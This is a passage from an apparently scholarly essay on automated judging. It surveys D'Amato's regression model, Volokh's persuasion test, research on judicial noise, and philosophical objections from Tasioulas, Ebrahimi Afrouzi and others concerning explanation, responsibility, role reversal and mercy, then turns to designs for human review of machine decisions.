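In *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges?*, the law professor Anthony D'Amato (1977) imagined a computer that decides which state's law applies when an accident happens outside the state where the court sits. Researchers would record about fifty facts from each reported case and mark the outcome as +1 if the plaintiff won and −1 if the defendant won. A statistical method called multiple regression would then find the weights that best fit the recorded outcomes. In its simplest form, the score of a new case is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₅₀*x*₅₀, where each *x* shows whether a fact is present and each *w* is the weight learned for it. The plaintiff wins if the score is positive. A score near 1 means the law strongly favours the plaintiff, and a score of 0.0037 means the case is almost evenly balanced.

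The guidance that American judges use in these cases lists the connections an accident may have with each state and tells judges to evaluate them "according to their relative importance". Like Montana's old speed law, it doesn't specify how important each one is. D'Amato thought past decisions already contained that information. If courts have treated a passenger hurt in a plane differently from one hurt in a car, the regression will show that the vehicle matters, without anyone having to explain why.

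D'Amato wanted to start cautiously, with procedure and choice of law, where he thought most people would prefer a cheap and prompt decision to a right one. Cases scoring between −0.05 and 0.05 could go to a higher court, and the computer would then learn from the court's ruling. A jury could still decide whether a defendant had driven negligently, and an operator would enter the answer as another fact. Courts sometimes refuse to apply another state's law because it offends their own state's public policy. On that question, which D'Amato called "a matter of weight, not a matter of fact", the computer would only make a suggestion to a human judge.

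Regression can weigh only the facts that someone has recorded. If no earlier case involved a ring, the man with the iron ring gets the same score as a man who used an iron bar. D'Amato relied on judges to mention the relevant facts in their opinions and on lawyers to sift them, but equity often begins when somebody notices a fact that nobody had thought relevant. Language models are less limited because they have learned from general text what rings are for and why legislatures ban weapons. They may therefore respond to a fact that appears in no precedent, but only experiments can show whether they respond as a good judge would.

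### Volokh's test

If the values aren't written down, nobody can check them by reading the program. Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, proposes checking the decisions instead, with a method he calls the Modified John Henry Test, after the railway worker in American folklore who raced a steam drill. A program and, say, ten human judges of average ability write opinions on the same ten cases. A panel of ten experts, perhaps retired judges, reads the opinions without knowing which ones the program wrote. The program passes if its opinions persuade the panel at least as often as those of the average human competitor.

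The program only has to match the average judge, because courts can't fill every post with the best ones. That average depends on the job, so a program meant for the Supreme Court would have to match experienced appellate judges.

Volokh uses persuasion as the criterion because lawyers have no agreed measure of correctness, especially for standards such as reasonableness. By persuasion he means that the reader comes to agree with the result, not just that they admire the opinion's craft. He would test fact-finding differently, on staged cases where the organisers know which witnesses are lying.

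A program could also choose its decisions by how persuasively it can justify them. For each possible result *r*, it would write the most persuasive opinion it could, *M*(*r*), estimate how persuasive that opinion was, *P*(*M*(*r*)), and choose the result with the highest estimate. For the driver who breaks a speed limit to get an injured passenger to hospital, it would write one opinion for conviction, on the grounds that the legislature made no exception and the court can't invent one, and another for acquittal, on the grounds that the legislature never meant to punish a rescue. If it rated the second more persuasive, it would acquit her, without anyone having to define equity or give emergencies a weight.

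The panel might be swayed by eloquence rather than merit. Volokh trusts retired judges to resist this, since they have spent decades listening to people paid to persuade them. Omissions may be harder to guard against. If an opinion convicting the man with the iron ring says only that he struck someone with an iron instrument, a reader who sees nothing else has no reason to object. The panel would need the case file too, and it would be safer if its members reached their own decisions before reading any opinion.

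### The argument from outcomes

Volokh's test rests on a general argument about machines that Richard Susskind, a British writer on law and technology, also makes. Tasioulas, in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, quotes Susskind's advice to look at the "outputs and benefits" of human work and ignore how humans do it. Susskind says people commit the "AI fallacy" when they assume a machine can do a job only by copying how people do it. Volokh compares judging to medicine, where patients would want a reliable diagnosis whether or not they called the system that produced it intelligent.

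He applies the argument even to compassion. If the organisers ask the panel which decisions are most compassionate, and the panel chooses the program's, then litigants would get more compassionate judgments from the program, even though it may be unable to feel compassion. He is equally unconcerned about whether the program follows legal rules or merely conforms to them.

Volokh also doesn't require the opinion to describe how the program reached its result, so he gives up an advantage of Bench-Capon's ranked models. He points out that human judges often can't say why they believed a witness or used their discretion as they did. They react to the case and then look for reasons that will persuade others.

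Volokh's argument doesn't assume that a program will be good at equity. The scholars Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman had called it an open question whether anyone could code for "equitable correction". Volokh answers in a footnote that software that fails his test in important areas isn't ready and may never be. In 2019 he also thought that a program able to write a complex, persuasive legal argument might never exist. Language models now routinely write long legal arguments, so courts could run his test.

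### When the experts disagree about the exception

Suppose the organisers include *Riggs v. Palmer*, in which a man who had murdered his grandfather claimed an inheritance under the grandfather's will. Six members of the panel agree with the majority, which refused the claim, and four agree with Judge Gray's dissent. A program that refuses the claim will probably do better than one that grants it. If two of the six change sides, the program that grants the claim will do better, even though neither program has changed.

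Volokh accepts that different panels will prefer different programs. For the highest courts, he suggests that elected politicians could sit on the panel, or experts whom voters choose for their legal philosophy, because politicians and voters already select American judges partly for their outlook. That may make the choice legitimate, but the test would then measure whether a program agrees with the panel about when to set a rule aside, not whether the panel's view is right. The people who appoint human judges also have views about equity, so disagreement among experts is not in itself a reason to prefer a human.

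A more practical problem is that exceptions are rare. Imagine a test of 100 cases, of which 98 need only an ordinary application of the law and two call for an exception. A program scores 92 by persuading the panel in 92 ordinary cases and neither exceptional one. The average judge scores 89 by persuading the panel in 88 ordinary cases and one exceptional one. The program passes without having shown any equity. The organisers could score the exceptional cases separately, but they would first have to decide which cases were exceptional, and experts disagree about that too.

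A panel could still reject a program that let Smith's creditor collect the same debt twice, since almost everyone would stop him. For disputed cases, the organisers could accept a range of answers. Volokh suggests something similar for private arbitration, where a consumer group and a business group would agree in advance on test cases and on the results, or ranges of results, that they expected. On MacCormick's account of reasonable disagreement, a program that stays within the range has done as much as a good judge would. But if the two groups can't agree even on a range, the program can only be compared with human arbitrators.

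### Noise and good reasons for departing from a rule

Programs often compare well with human judges because human judges are inconsistent, as Selden complained of the Chancellors. *Noise* (2021), by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, makes a modern version of his complaint. The book distinguishes this inconsistency, which it calls noise, from bias, which is error in a consistent direction.

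They divide noise into three kinds. Suppose two judges sentence the same ten defendants. If one gives an average of seven years and the other five, the difference is level noise. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise* uses a similar example. If their averages match but one judge is harsher on burglars and the other on fraudsters, the difference is pattern noise. Occasion noise is variation within one person, as when a judge sentences more severely after their football team loses. It can be large outside the courts too. According to Marketplace's *when noise influences decision making* (2021), when software developers estimated the time needed for the same task on two different days, their estimates differed by 71% on average.

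The book's most striking legal example comes from *Refugee Roulette* (Schoenholtz, Ramji-Nogales and Schrag, 2007), a study of asylum in the United States, where one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. Both judges sat in the Miami immigration court and all the applicants were Colombian, so differences between countries can't explain the gap. *Refugee Roulette* also found that an applicant's chances depended strongly on the judge's gender and previous career, and on whether the applicant had a lawyer.

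Some variation comes from differences in the cases judges hear. TRAC, a research group that analyses US government records, points out that a judge may deny more claims because fewer valid ones come before that court. But GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, still found large gaps after controlling for several such factors. Among people who had applied on their own initiative, not as a defence against deportation, applicants in 14 of 19 courts were at least four times as likely to win before the most generous judge as before the least generous. The gaps have persisted. Latin Times reports that between 2018 and 2023 some judges in Minnesota granted 11% of claims while others granted 60%.

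Sunstein argues that an algorithm would give an asylum seeker the same answer on Monday as on Wednesday. This is true of a program like D'Amato's, which always returns the same score for the same facts. Language models usually generate their words partly at random, so a model may decide the same file differently on two runs unless the operator turns the randomness off. Even then, two lawyers may describe the same facts in different words and get different answers. Programs are still easier to test for inconsistency than human judges are. Volokh notes that a tester can give a program the same case twice, changing only the defendant's race, and clear the first run from its memory, which is impossible with a human judge.

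Consistent decisions can also be wrong. Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm?*, grants that algorithms can perpetuate discrimination, as Buckland feared for asylum rulings. A program that learned only from the harsher Miami judge would be very consistent, but it would repeat that judge's harshness.

Tasioulas objects that Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein treat discretion to depart from rules as noisy in itself. If there are objective reasons for departing from a rule in some cases, and judges reliably respond to them, the resulting variation isn't noise. For example, a judge may fine one of two drivers caught going 90 miles per hour and excuse the other because her passenger was bleeding. The judge would look erratic in a table listing only speeds and penalties, because the table would omit the reason for the exception. The question is therefore whether people or programs respond more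 reliably to such reasons.

Asylum decisions vary with the judge's gender and previous career, which counts against human judges because neither is a reason to grant a claim. But this evidence bears more on reasonableness than on equity. Immigration judges mostly apply a standard, deciding whether an applicant's fear of persecution is well founded, and seldom have to override a clear rule.

Evidence about equity is harder to get from outcomes. Suppose twenty judges hear cases like the bleeding passenger's, and seventeen overlook the injury and convict, while three notice it and acquit. A program trained to match the usual verdict will convict every time, removing the variation by eliminating the three right decisions. If the three judges acquitted only because they liked the driver's manner, the same program would have corrected a mistake. The verdicts are identical in both versions, so whoever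 trains the program also has to look at the judges' reasons.

Noise matters less where the law allows several results. Tasioulas gives the example of sentencing, where two judges may give indistinguishable offenders different terms within the permitted range. People disagree about whether this is unfair. A program could remove the difference with little loss of equity by giving both the same term, since either term was acceptable.

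### Access to justice

Both the test and the argument from noise compare a program with a human judge, but many people never get a judge's decision. D'Amato discussed a similar problem in psychotherapy. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote DOCTOR, a program that imitated a therapist by turning patients' statements into questions. When some psychiatrists wanted to use it on patients, Weizenbaum was appalled and argued that computers should not be given "tasks that demand wisdom". D'Amato replied that most people couldn't afford a therapist, so their choice was between a program and nothing.

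Supporters of automated judges say the same about courts. Tasioulas cites Susskind's *Online Courts and the Future of Justice* (2019), which put the backlog at 30 million cases in India and 100 million in Brazil, figures that are now several years old. The book also cited an OECD finding that only 46% of the world's people live under the protection of the law. Tasioulas adds that it is harder to persuade voters in democracies to increase spending on courts than on health or security, which makes cheap automation attractive to governments.

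This also matters for equity. If the debtor in Smith's example can't afford to contest the claim in court, he pays twice. A mediocre program that heard his case for free might serve him better than an excellent judge he can't afford to go before.

D'Amato saw that the comparison with therapy was imperfect, because the parties don't pay the judge and small claims mostly depend on disputed facts, which his computer couldn't settle. Most of the expense he had in mind came from lawyers arguing over procedure. Volokh also expects programs to reduce legal fees, because businesses will pay for software that writes legal arguments and courts can then adapt it cheaply.

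The argument from access is strongest when the realistic alternative is no decision or one that comes years too late. It is much weaker in serious criminal cases, and D'Amato himself thought that a right decision always seems preferable to a cheap one when a defendant's life is at stake.

### How litigants and the public would respond

A cheap court would also attract different cases, and the people who use it would behave differently. Blass uses this to object to the whole argument from outcomes in *Observing the Effects of Automating the Judicial System with Behavioral Equivalence*. Computer scientists call two systems behaviourally equivalent if an observer can't tell them apart. For example, one program might add 47 and 85 digit by digit, while another adds one to the first number and subtracts one from the second until the second reaches zero. Both give 132, so a user who sees only the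 answer can't distinguish them. A programmer who watches the steps can, because the first program takes three and the second takes 85.

Volokh's panel sees only opinions, but litigants, prosecutors, journalists and voters see other things and may act on them. Blass argues that even if a program could reproduce every ruling a court would have made, installing it would change the legal system.

One reason is that litigants would change what they submit. Blass imagines a judge who always rules for whichever side hires a certain expert witness. The effect is small while nobody knows this, but if the judge announced it, everyone would try to hire the witness. A program that is more predictable than a judge could have the same effect, even if it decided cases the same way.

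The Sentencing Reform Act of 1984 was meant to reduce noise among American federal judges by limiting their discretion and making their sentences more alike. According to Blass, it unexpectedly led most defendants to take plea deals to avoid a trial and a sentence under the new guidelines. The reformers had concentrated on judges without considering how more predictable sentences would affect prosecutors and defendants.

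Volokh points out that if anyone can run the judging program, a rich litigant could try thousands of versions of a case to find the one that does best. Equity is especially vulnerable to this problem because, as Smith argues, its usual targets are opportunists. A creditor could redraft his letters until he found a wording that got the debtor to pay without giving the program enough to infer a promise not to sue. The program would have learned about bad faith from people who had no chance to test their wording on it.

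Volokh takes the danger seriously because a single program might hear every case in a state, so a flaw in it would be far more useful to whoever found it than a similar weakness in one human judge. Litigants already exploit such weaknesses when they hire a lawyer whom the judge likes. Volokh suggests that several independently designed programs could vote on a case. Keeping the programs secret would make it harder for litigants to rehearse arguments on them, but would also stop outside groups from checking them for bias.

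Other changes would affect people who never go to court. In 2020 a grand juror in the case of Breonna Taylor, a woman whom police had killed in Kentucky, publicly contradicted the state's Attorney General about how the jury had reached its decision, and protests followed. Blass notes that if a program had assessed the evidence, there might have been nobody to speak out.

Blass's argument shows that a government can't use a program's success in matching past decisions to predict what will happen once people know that a program is deciding. He doesn't conclude that courts should stay as they are. Someone will notice any change, and some changes are worth making. To learn the effects of this one, someone would have to try the program on real disputes. Volokh's proposal to begin with arbitration would allow this, although the businesses that signed up would have chosen the program, unlike a defendant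 in a criminal court.

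## The view that judging requires a human judge

Testing a program on real disputes, as Volokh suggests, would show how well it decides them and how people respond. Some opponents of automated judges think no such result could settle whether a program should judge. Their arguments go back at least to 1976, when two American computer scientists quarrelled about what people should let computers do.

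### Weizenbaum and McCarthy

Joseph Weizenbaum, who had written DOCTOR, a program that imitated a therapist, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* that people should never hand certain tasks to computers. John McCarthy, who named the field of artificial intelligence, wrote a hostile review, and each man then replied to the other. Later writers often reduce the dispute to a question they attribute to McCarthy about what judges know that nobody could tell a computer. Neither man's reply mentions judges. The two argued about psychotherapy, but most of their points also apply to courts.

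In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) thought a computer's intelligence would always be alien to ours in some human affairs, because it would learn about the world through experiences unlike a human being's. He denied having claimed that computers could never reason as powerfully as people, and he saw no way to set a limit on how intelligent a computer might become.

He also thought that computers shouldn't be given some tasks, even if they performed them successfully. Lobotomy, he pointed out, "cures" certain mental disorders too, but it harms the patient. He feared that people whose therapist was a machine would come to see themselves as mere objects. He admitted that many surgeons come to see their patients that way, but thought a surgeon should keep some sense of the patient as a whole person.

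McCarthy (1976), in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, rejected both points. He wrote that people who are deaf and blind come to see the world in surprisingly similar ways to everyone else, despite having very different experiences. He preferred to say that lobotomy doesn't cure anybody, because it destroys essential parts of the personality. He thought computer therapists were premature and wasn't promoting them, but he wanted to debate whether it was immoral even to try to build one if the builders tested it for benefits and side effects, as doctors test other treatments.

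People debating machine judges often conflate two claims. The first is that a machine cannot exercise equity or judge what is reasonable, which goes further than Weizenbaum's point about alien intelligence. The second is that it should not, even if it could, which is the kind of claim he made about therapy. Tests of a program's decisions can provide evidence for or against the first claim but barely bear on the second. McCarthy blurs this distinction in his answer about lobotomy, because he counts every harm to the patient as a failure of the treatment. The same reasoning answers some objections to machine judges. If litigants came away feeling humiliated, for example, researchers could measure that and treat it as a defect in the service. But this doesn't answer someone who thinks that a machine wrongs even satisfied litigants.

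McCarthy's example also proves less than he wanted. People who are deaf and blind lack two senses, but they still have bodies and families, and others can hurt them or break promises to them. Language models don't live a human life, but they have learned from an enormous amount of writing by people who do, including a great deal about broken promises. Whether that is enough is largely a question for experiments.

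Weizenbaum relied on a distinction between deciding and choosing, according to Just Tech's summary of his book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. Deciding is a computation, so people can program it, while choosing comes from judgement, which takes in emotions and other things that no calculation includes. Calling a verdict a choice doesn't prove that a machine can't reach it. Later writers have tried to explain what would be missing if a machine reached a verdict.

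### Following the law and conforming to it

Suppose two judges each order a tenant to pay overdue rent. One has read the lease and the statute, and the other tossed a coin. Both decisions conform to the law, but only the judge who read the documents followed it. Volokh thinks conformity is enough as long as it is reliable. Tasioulas thinks it isn't, and his argument has five steps:

1. The rule of law requires officials to announce clear, stable rules and then to decide by them. Its main value is that it respects people's rational autonomy, their capacity to step back from desires and habits, weigh the reasons for and against an action, and act on the result.
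2. A court fully respects that capacity only if the decision-maker reached the decision because the law required it, can give the litigant those reasons, and takes responsibility for the decision.
3. Taking responsibility in this way involves making commitments, which only a being with rational autonomy can do.
4. Machines don't have rational autonomy.
5. So a machine's decision can't fully respect the litigant, even when it is legally correct.

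Tasioulas illustrates the idea with a passage from Plato's *Laws* about two kinds of doctor. Slave doctors, who mostly treat slaves, rush from one patient to the next and prescribe by trial and error, without explaining anything. The free doctor investigates the illness, learns from the patient, and prescribes nothing until the patient has agreed. Tasioulas likens the slave doctor to a machine-learning system, and the free doctor to a judge who hears both sides and answers their arguments. The comparison has dated a little, because a language model can listen at length, explain itself and answer questions, while a judge with a heavy caseload may have to rush.

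Much of the argument concerns explanation, for which Tasioulas sets a demanding test. There must be an explanation that an ordinary litigant can follow, that justifies the decision, and that describes what actually produced it. He mentions a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies by checking for snow in the background. It was mostly right, but for a bad reason. He uses the term "fool's gold" for a justification that someone adds afterwards and that played no part in the decision.

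The husky example mixes two complaints, however. One is that the program will fail when someone photographs a wolf indoors, which wouldn't apply to a machine that never failed. The other is that a litigant deserves the real reason for a decision even if the result would always have been right. Only the second complaint is about respect, and it doesn't apply to every program. When a program uses Bench-Capon's ranked values, its explanation is the computation that produced the result. Tasioulas allows that old-fashioned rule-based systems of this kind might overcome the problem of explanation, so his case against them depends on responsibility.

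When a judge rejects a claim, the claimant can at least say that a particular person considered the case and takes responsibility for the decision. Tasioulas thinks this has value even to a litigant who is sure the judge was wrong, and it may be one reason people want a court hearing even when they expect to lose. He quotes the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who would herself prefer the algorithm but found that the offenders she worked with preferred a human, even knowing that a human might make more errors.

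One objection is that people are responsible for machines too, since someone chose the training data and some official decided to install the program. Tasioulas accepts this but calls it a different kind of responsibility. The official answers for a general policy to everyone the program affects, and may never have heard of a particular asylum seeker whose claim the program refused. That seems right, although a government could narrow the gap by requiring a named official to sign each refusal and defend it in public. That official would need to read the file, which would reduce the savings from automation.

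A second reply is that human judges also fall short. They often decide first and find reasons afterwards, as Volokh says, and their stated reasons may be no more genuine than a machine's. Tasioulas answers that human judges could at least do better, and that a shared human nature helps people to interpret one another. The possibility of improvement matters to citizens who want to reform their courts, but it matters less to a litigant whose own judge decided the case first and found the reasons later.

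The premise that machines lack rational autonomy also needs more support than it gets. Tasioulas relies on a conception of AI in which a system pursues any goal its builders give it, even maximizing the number of paper clips, and never evaluates the goal itself. Language models can discuss whether a goal is worth pursuing, and they sometimes refuse instructions on moral grounds. This doesn't show that they make commitments. A person who commits to something can later be ashamed of having betrayed it, and it is unclear whether a model that its owner can retrain is capable of anything similar. But the premise is now disputed in the philosophy of mind, so a lawyer can't take it for granted.

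Tasioulas doesn't rule out machine judges, because gains in consistency or speed might outweigh the lost respect in some areas of law. He also leaves equity and mercy out of the argument, because he thinks a judge who sets a rule aside to do justice departs from the rule of law, perhaps rightly. His objection is therefore as strong for a routine claim over unpaid rent as for the man with the iron ring, and it gives no special reason to keep human judges for the cases that need equity.

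### The syntax monster

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, requires less of a judge than Tasioulas does and draws a stronger conclusion. He imagines a "syntax monster" that has studied the patterns in existing texts and can predict, word for word, the opinion a human judge would have written for any case. He also imagines a Martian, borrowed from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who predicts the same opinion from the positions of particles and the forces between them.

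Suppose the opinion orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. The Martian can truthfully say only that, given how the particles were arranged, a human judge's printer would have produced those words, and the monster only that those characters tend to follow certain others. Neither answer gives Tom a reason why he ought to pay, and Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks he could fairly laugh and leave. Nobody would raise this objection if the monster replaced an economist who forecasts the market, because economists also rely on correlations.

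The argument can be put like this:

1. In any legal system worth having, a judge must decide on a basis that at least purports to justify the result, such as a rule, a precedent or a value.
2. AI systems that learn from data decide on the basis of correlations.
3. A correlation doesn't purport to justify anything.
4. So the decisions of such systems aren't valid legal decisions, even if they match a good judge's word for word.

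The premise about judges is easy to satisfy. "Because there is a rule" would be enough, even if the rule were stupid. Ebrahimi Afrouzi also grants the machine perfect accuracy and is willing to suppose that it understands language, and he doesn't need to deny that it might be conscious. Volokh would answer that the machine's opinion already contains reasons, and anyone can check whether they support the result. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that those reasons had nothing to do with the decision. He adds that in many cases several results are defensible, and the court's choice is right partly because the court reached it by reasoning.

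Critics can object that human judges' decisions are also produced by something other than reasons, since brain cells follow the laws of physics. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks this compares the wrong levels, because activity in brain cells corresponds to current in a computer's circuits, and a judge's conscious reasoning corresponds to a program's statistics. But a defender of machines can reply that a language model may correlate patterns and also, at a higher level of description, apply a rule about debts, much as a judge's brain does both. Ebrahimi Afrouzi rules this out by saying that an algorithm reduces to its electronics, while a mind doesn't reduce to the brain. Many philosophers would accept the claim about minds, but the claim about algorithms is harder to accept because the same program can run on very different hardware.

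Ebrahimi Afrouzi also holds that a machine which "decides" a case is predicting what people will regard as correct. His example is software that flags hate speech. In research he cites, people were more lenient when they judged whether a post broke a rule against hate speech than when they judged whether it contained hate speech, so software trained on the judgements about rule-breaking matched human decisions better. He regards this as only an improvement in prediction. The finding is still relevant to equity, because it suggests that some of people's reluctance to enforce a rule to the letter gets into the training data when the labellers judge violations themselves.

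The description of AI as prediction fits current models less well than older ones. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer and compute the answer partly from that text. Developers also train them by rewarding answers that pass a check, such as a correct proof or working code, whether or not a person would have given the same answer. Even so, the written reasons may not determine the answer.

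Experimenters can test whether a model's stated reasons affect its verdict. They could give it the case of the man with the iron ring, let it write its reasoning, and then replace the sentence about the legislature's purpose with one that points the other way. If the model still acquits him, the sentence probably did not affect the verdict. If the verdict changes with the reason across many such cases, it is hard to maintain that the reason had no effect. A critic could still say that this is only one correlation influencing another, but that objection rests entirely on a theory of what reasoning is, not on any difference between the machine's behaviour and a judge's.

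The argument covers only systems that learn from data, so it does not seem to apply to programs with hand-written rules. Yet Ebrahimi Afrouzi also uses it to condemn the automated payment orders that judges in many jurisdictions copy from software. If the software merely applies a rule about unpaid debts, "because there is a rule" would be a true account of what it did, and it is hard to see what that account lacks.

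He admits that juries are the hardest case for him, because they give no reasons for their verdicts and each juror may have voted on a different ground. He suggests that jurors only settle facts, for which correlations are good enough, or that each vote has its own reason even if the verdict as a whole has none. He isn't sure that either answer works and may have to limit his argument to trials without a jury. The first answer fails for negligence, because an American jury that finds a driver careless has evaluated her conduct, as MacCormick insisted, and Michigan's jury instruction leaves that evaluation to the jurors. American law therefore already accepts binding decisions about reasonableness whose reasons are never disclosed. Each juror presumably had some reason, but litigants cannot verify this.

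### Whether a machine's opinion should persuade anyone

Some legal scholars object to measuring a program's ability to judge by how persuasive its opinions are. They see a judicial opinion as a record of the judge's work, which includes questioning witnesses, assessing their answers in the light of experience, and working out how the law applies to what happened. A program can write an opinion without doing this work. On this view, a convincing opinion shows that the program writes well but not whether it can judge, just as a convincing account of an experiment is worthless if nobody carried out the experiment.

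The objection is right about some parts of a judicial opinion. When a judge writes that she believed the patrolman, readers rely on her having watched him testify and noticed whether he hesitated, which they cannot check from the opinion. But when she argues that a ban on iron weapons was never meant to cover rings, they can weigh the argument themselves, and it is no worse if a program wrote it. Volokh's panel could fairly assess such arguments. In his staged tests of fact-finding, eloquence would not help the program.

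The remaining claim is that programs work so differently from judges that no improvement could close the gap. Its supporters often argue that machines process language without understanding people. If so, the lack of understanding should show up in decisions, at least in unusual cases, and anyone who expects this should be willing to examine decisions for it. If it would never show up, the claim becomes the same as Ebrahimi Afrouzi's, and the same replies apply.

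### Judges who could stand in the dock

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that democratic equality requires those who judge to be open to judgment themselves. The person deciding and the person awaiting the decision should be able, in some meaningful sense, to change places. A juror who convicts a driver of carelessness, for example, probably drives too and could one day be the defendant. A machine can't become a defendant, so they conclude that the legal system shouldn't have robot judges, however good, until it has robot defendants. They don't rest the argument on machine error because they expect objections of that kind to weaken as technology improves.

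The possibility of changing places with the defendant is meant to make jurors take the decision more seriously, because they think "there but for the grace of God go I." It is also meant to make the verdict an act of self-government, because people who live under a law are applying it to one of their own. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson treat the criminal jury as the clearest example, though they don't claim that juries were invented to serve this purpose.

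Real courts meet this ideal only loosely. A citizen who rules on an asylum claim does not risk deportation to the applicant's country, and an adult judge will never again be tried as a child. Defenders can reply that the judge might have been born elsewhere and was once young, but this only requires the judge to imagine being the other person, not to be vulnerable to the decision. MacCormick's ideal deliberator also does this, and people could test whether a program can take up another person's point of view well enough to decide fairly.

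Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, rejects the argument even though he opposes AI judges on other grounds. He accepts that role reversal is necessary when humans judge one another, but he thinks it serves further ends, which a court with AI judges might achieve in other ways. Restraint in punishment is a plausible example. People who may have to live under a penalty have a reason not to make it savage, which a king above the law lacks. Legislators and the program's designers would share that reason if they had to submit their own cases to the AI judge.

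This reply works against someone who values role reversal for its effects, but not against someone who thinks citizens have a right to be judged by their equals. The second view is closer to that of Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), who say in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* that they would keep human judgment as a matter of duty, even if machines were better in every practical respect. The disagreement is then about how much such a right is worth. A defendant facing prison may care a good deal about having twelve fellow citizens decide, while two traders with a small claim may not care at all.

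### Mercy

In their later article, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez add that role reversal makes mercy easier, that a humane legal system depends on mercy, and that nobody could automate mercy, even in principle. Brennan-Marquez has since put the last point more cautiously. UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which summarizes a lecture he gave that February, describes mercy as "far harder" to automate than justice.

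Mercy differs from justice because justice gives people what they deserve, and mercy is by definition undeserved. Mercy also differs from equity. The man with the iron ring did nothing that the legislature meant to punish, so a judge who acquits him gives him what he deserves. A judge shows mercy when she gives a short sentence to a guilty man who deserves a long one. The argument against automation is that a program computes its answer from rules or from past decisions about what people deserve, so it cannot arrive at mercy.

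A defender of automation can accept all of that and instead train the program on the many recorded cases in which governors granted pardons or judges showed leniency. The program could then learn when people tend to be merciful. Tasioulas points out that written law can also contain mercy, as when sentencing guidelines treat an offender's repentance as a ground for leniency. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez could answer that an offender can claim a reduction that the guidelines require, so it is no longer a gift.

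Their answer raises the question of whether mercy responds to reasons. *Mercy in Context* cites the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who compares a merciful judge to the reader of a novel. Such a judge considers the whole story of a person's life, including hardships that the criminal law normally ignores. On this account, mercy responds to facts about the offender, and a program could respond to them too if somebody put them in the file. Sheppard's wheel of fortune could dispense a mercy that responded to no facts, but few people would call the result humane.

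On an intermediate view, an offender's terrible childhood might make leniency good without making it a duty, as with most gifts. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez could then say that only a person can give such a gift, because a machine has nothing of its own to give up. But a judge doesn't give up anything of her own either, because she punishes on behalf of the state. The state also sometimes forgives people without considering them individually, as when President Carter pardoned Vietnam War draft evaders as a class in 1977. Whether that pardon was mercy in the full sense is debatable, but the answer made little practical difference to the men it freed from prosecution.

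Not everyone thinks a legal system needs mercy. Tasioulas notes that Kant regarded mercy towards offenders as the highest injustice, with a narrow exception for offences against the ruler, and called equity "a mute divinity that must not be heard". A follower of Kant would think better of a program that could not show mercy or apply equity.

### If the machine's decisions were flawless

If a program always reached the decision the best possible judge would have reached, including every justified exception, it would acquit the man with the iron ring and stop the creditor from collecting twice. Weizenbaum's worry about alien intelligence would then be much weaker, because an alien understanding that never led to a wrong decision would be hard to tell from a human one. His other worry, that people would come to think of themselves as objects, could still come true, and finding out would require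 studying people who had lived with courts that used the program.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi designed his argument to hold even in this case. It does if the program only predicts what a judge would write. If the program instead reasons from the law to the result, the argument holds only for those who accept his view of what a computation can be. Role reversal still holds as a claim about rights, and the part of Tasioulas's argument that concerns responsibility also holds. An asylum seeker whom the perfect program turned away would have no legal complaint, but nobody would have considered her case and decided to refuse her. Mercy is harder to assess because there may be no flawless decision about it. If a judge could grant or refuse leniency without making a mistake, perfect accuracy doesn't determine what the program should do.

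The strength of the surviving objections depends on what an automated judge would replace. A debtor who can't afford to defend himself wouldn't lose a hearing before a human judge, because he wouldn't have had one. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks this comparison concedes too much, because courts are slow and expensive as a result of political choices about funding, and governments could choose differently. But governments have been slow to do so, and the debtor's case has to be decided now.

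## The view that machines should apply rules and humans grant exceptions

A debtor who can't afford a lawyer needs a quick, cheap decision, while many worries about machine judges concern unusual cases. An obvious compromise is to have a program decide routine claims and let anyone who thinks a rule is unjust in their case ask a person for an exception.

England had a similar arrangement for centuries, in which the ordinary courts applied their rules and the Chancellor heard petitions. In a modern version, Smith's creditor, who has already taken payment, files his claim with a program, which finds no formal cancellation of the debt and orders the debtor to pay again. The debtor then tells a judge about the promise not to sue, and the judge stops the creditor. The program doesn't have to recognise bad faith, because the debtor points it out to the judge.

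Supporters can also argue that a person would answer each claimant who asked for an exception and take responsibility for the answer, as Tasioulas wants, and that humans would still decide when to show mercy. Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, grants that working with machines might free judges to be "more thoughtful, just, and humane", but most of her article is about how it could go wrong.

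One difficulty with this view is that whoever codes the rule decides much of what the human will have to correct. In the experiment that Sheppard cited, some groups of programmers had to code traffic laws according to their letter and others according to their intent. Crootof reports that, for the same driving, the "letter" programs issued about 498 speeding tickets on average and the "intent" programs 1.5. A court that used a "letter" program would face hundreds of pleas for leniency that an "intent" program would never provoke.

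### Three designs for human review

Designers can bring in a person at different points. Each choice puts the main burden on somebody different.

| Design | What the claimant must do | What the machine must do | What the reviewer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal on request | Realise that the decision may be wrong, and object in time | Explain the decision well enough for someone to contest it | Consider the case afresh, including facts the machine never had |
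| Automatic referral | Get the unusual facts into the file | Recognise that a case is unusual | Decide the referred cases, without seeing the rest |
| Approval of every decision | Nothing extra | Draft a decision that doesn't hide its weak points | Read every file closely enough to disagree |

Suppose an agency decides 10,000 claims a year, of which 200 deserve an exception. If it relies on appeals to find them and only half of those claimants appeal, the other 100 never get a hearing. They are likely to include people who read badly, are ill or are afraid of officials. Appeals also reveal only some kinds of error. Crootof cites the legal scholar Susan Morse, who points out that people challenge a benefits program for being too strict, not for being too generous. Morse expects this to push governments towards leniency, but the Dutch and Australian governments kept very strict systems for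 years despite complaints.

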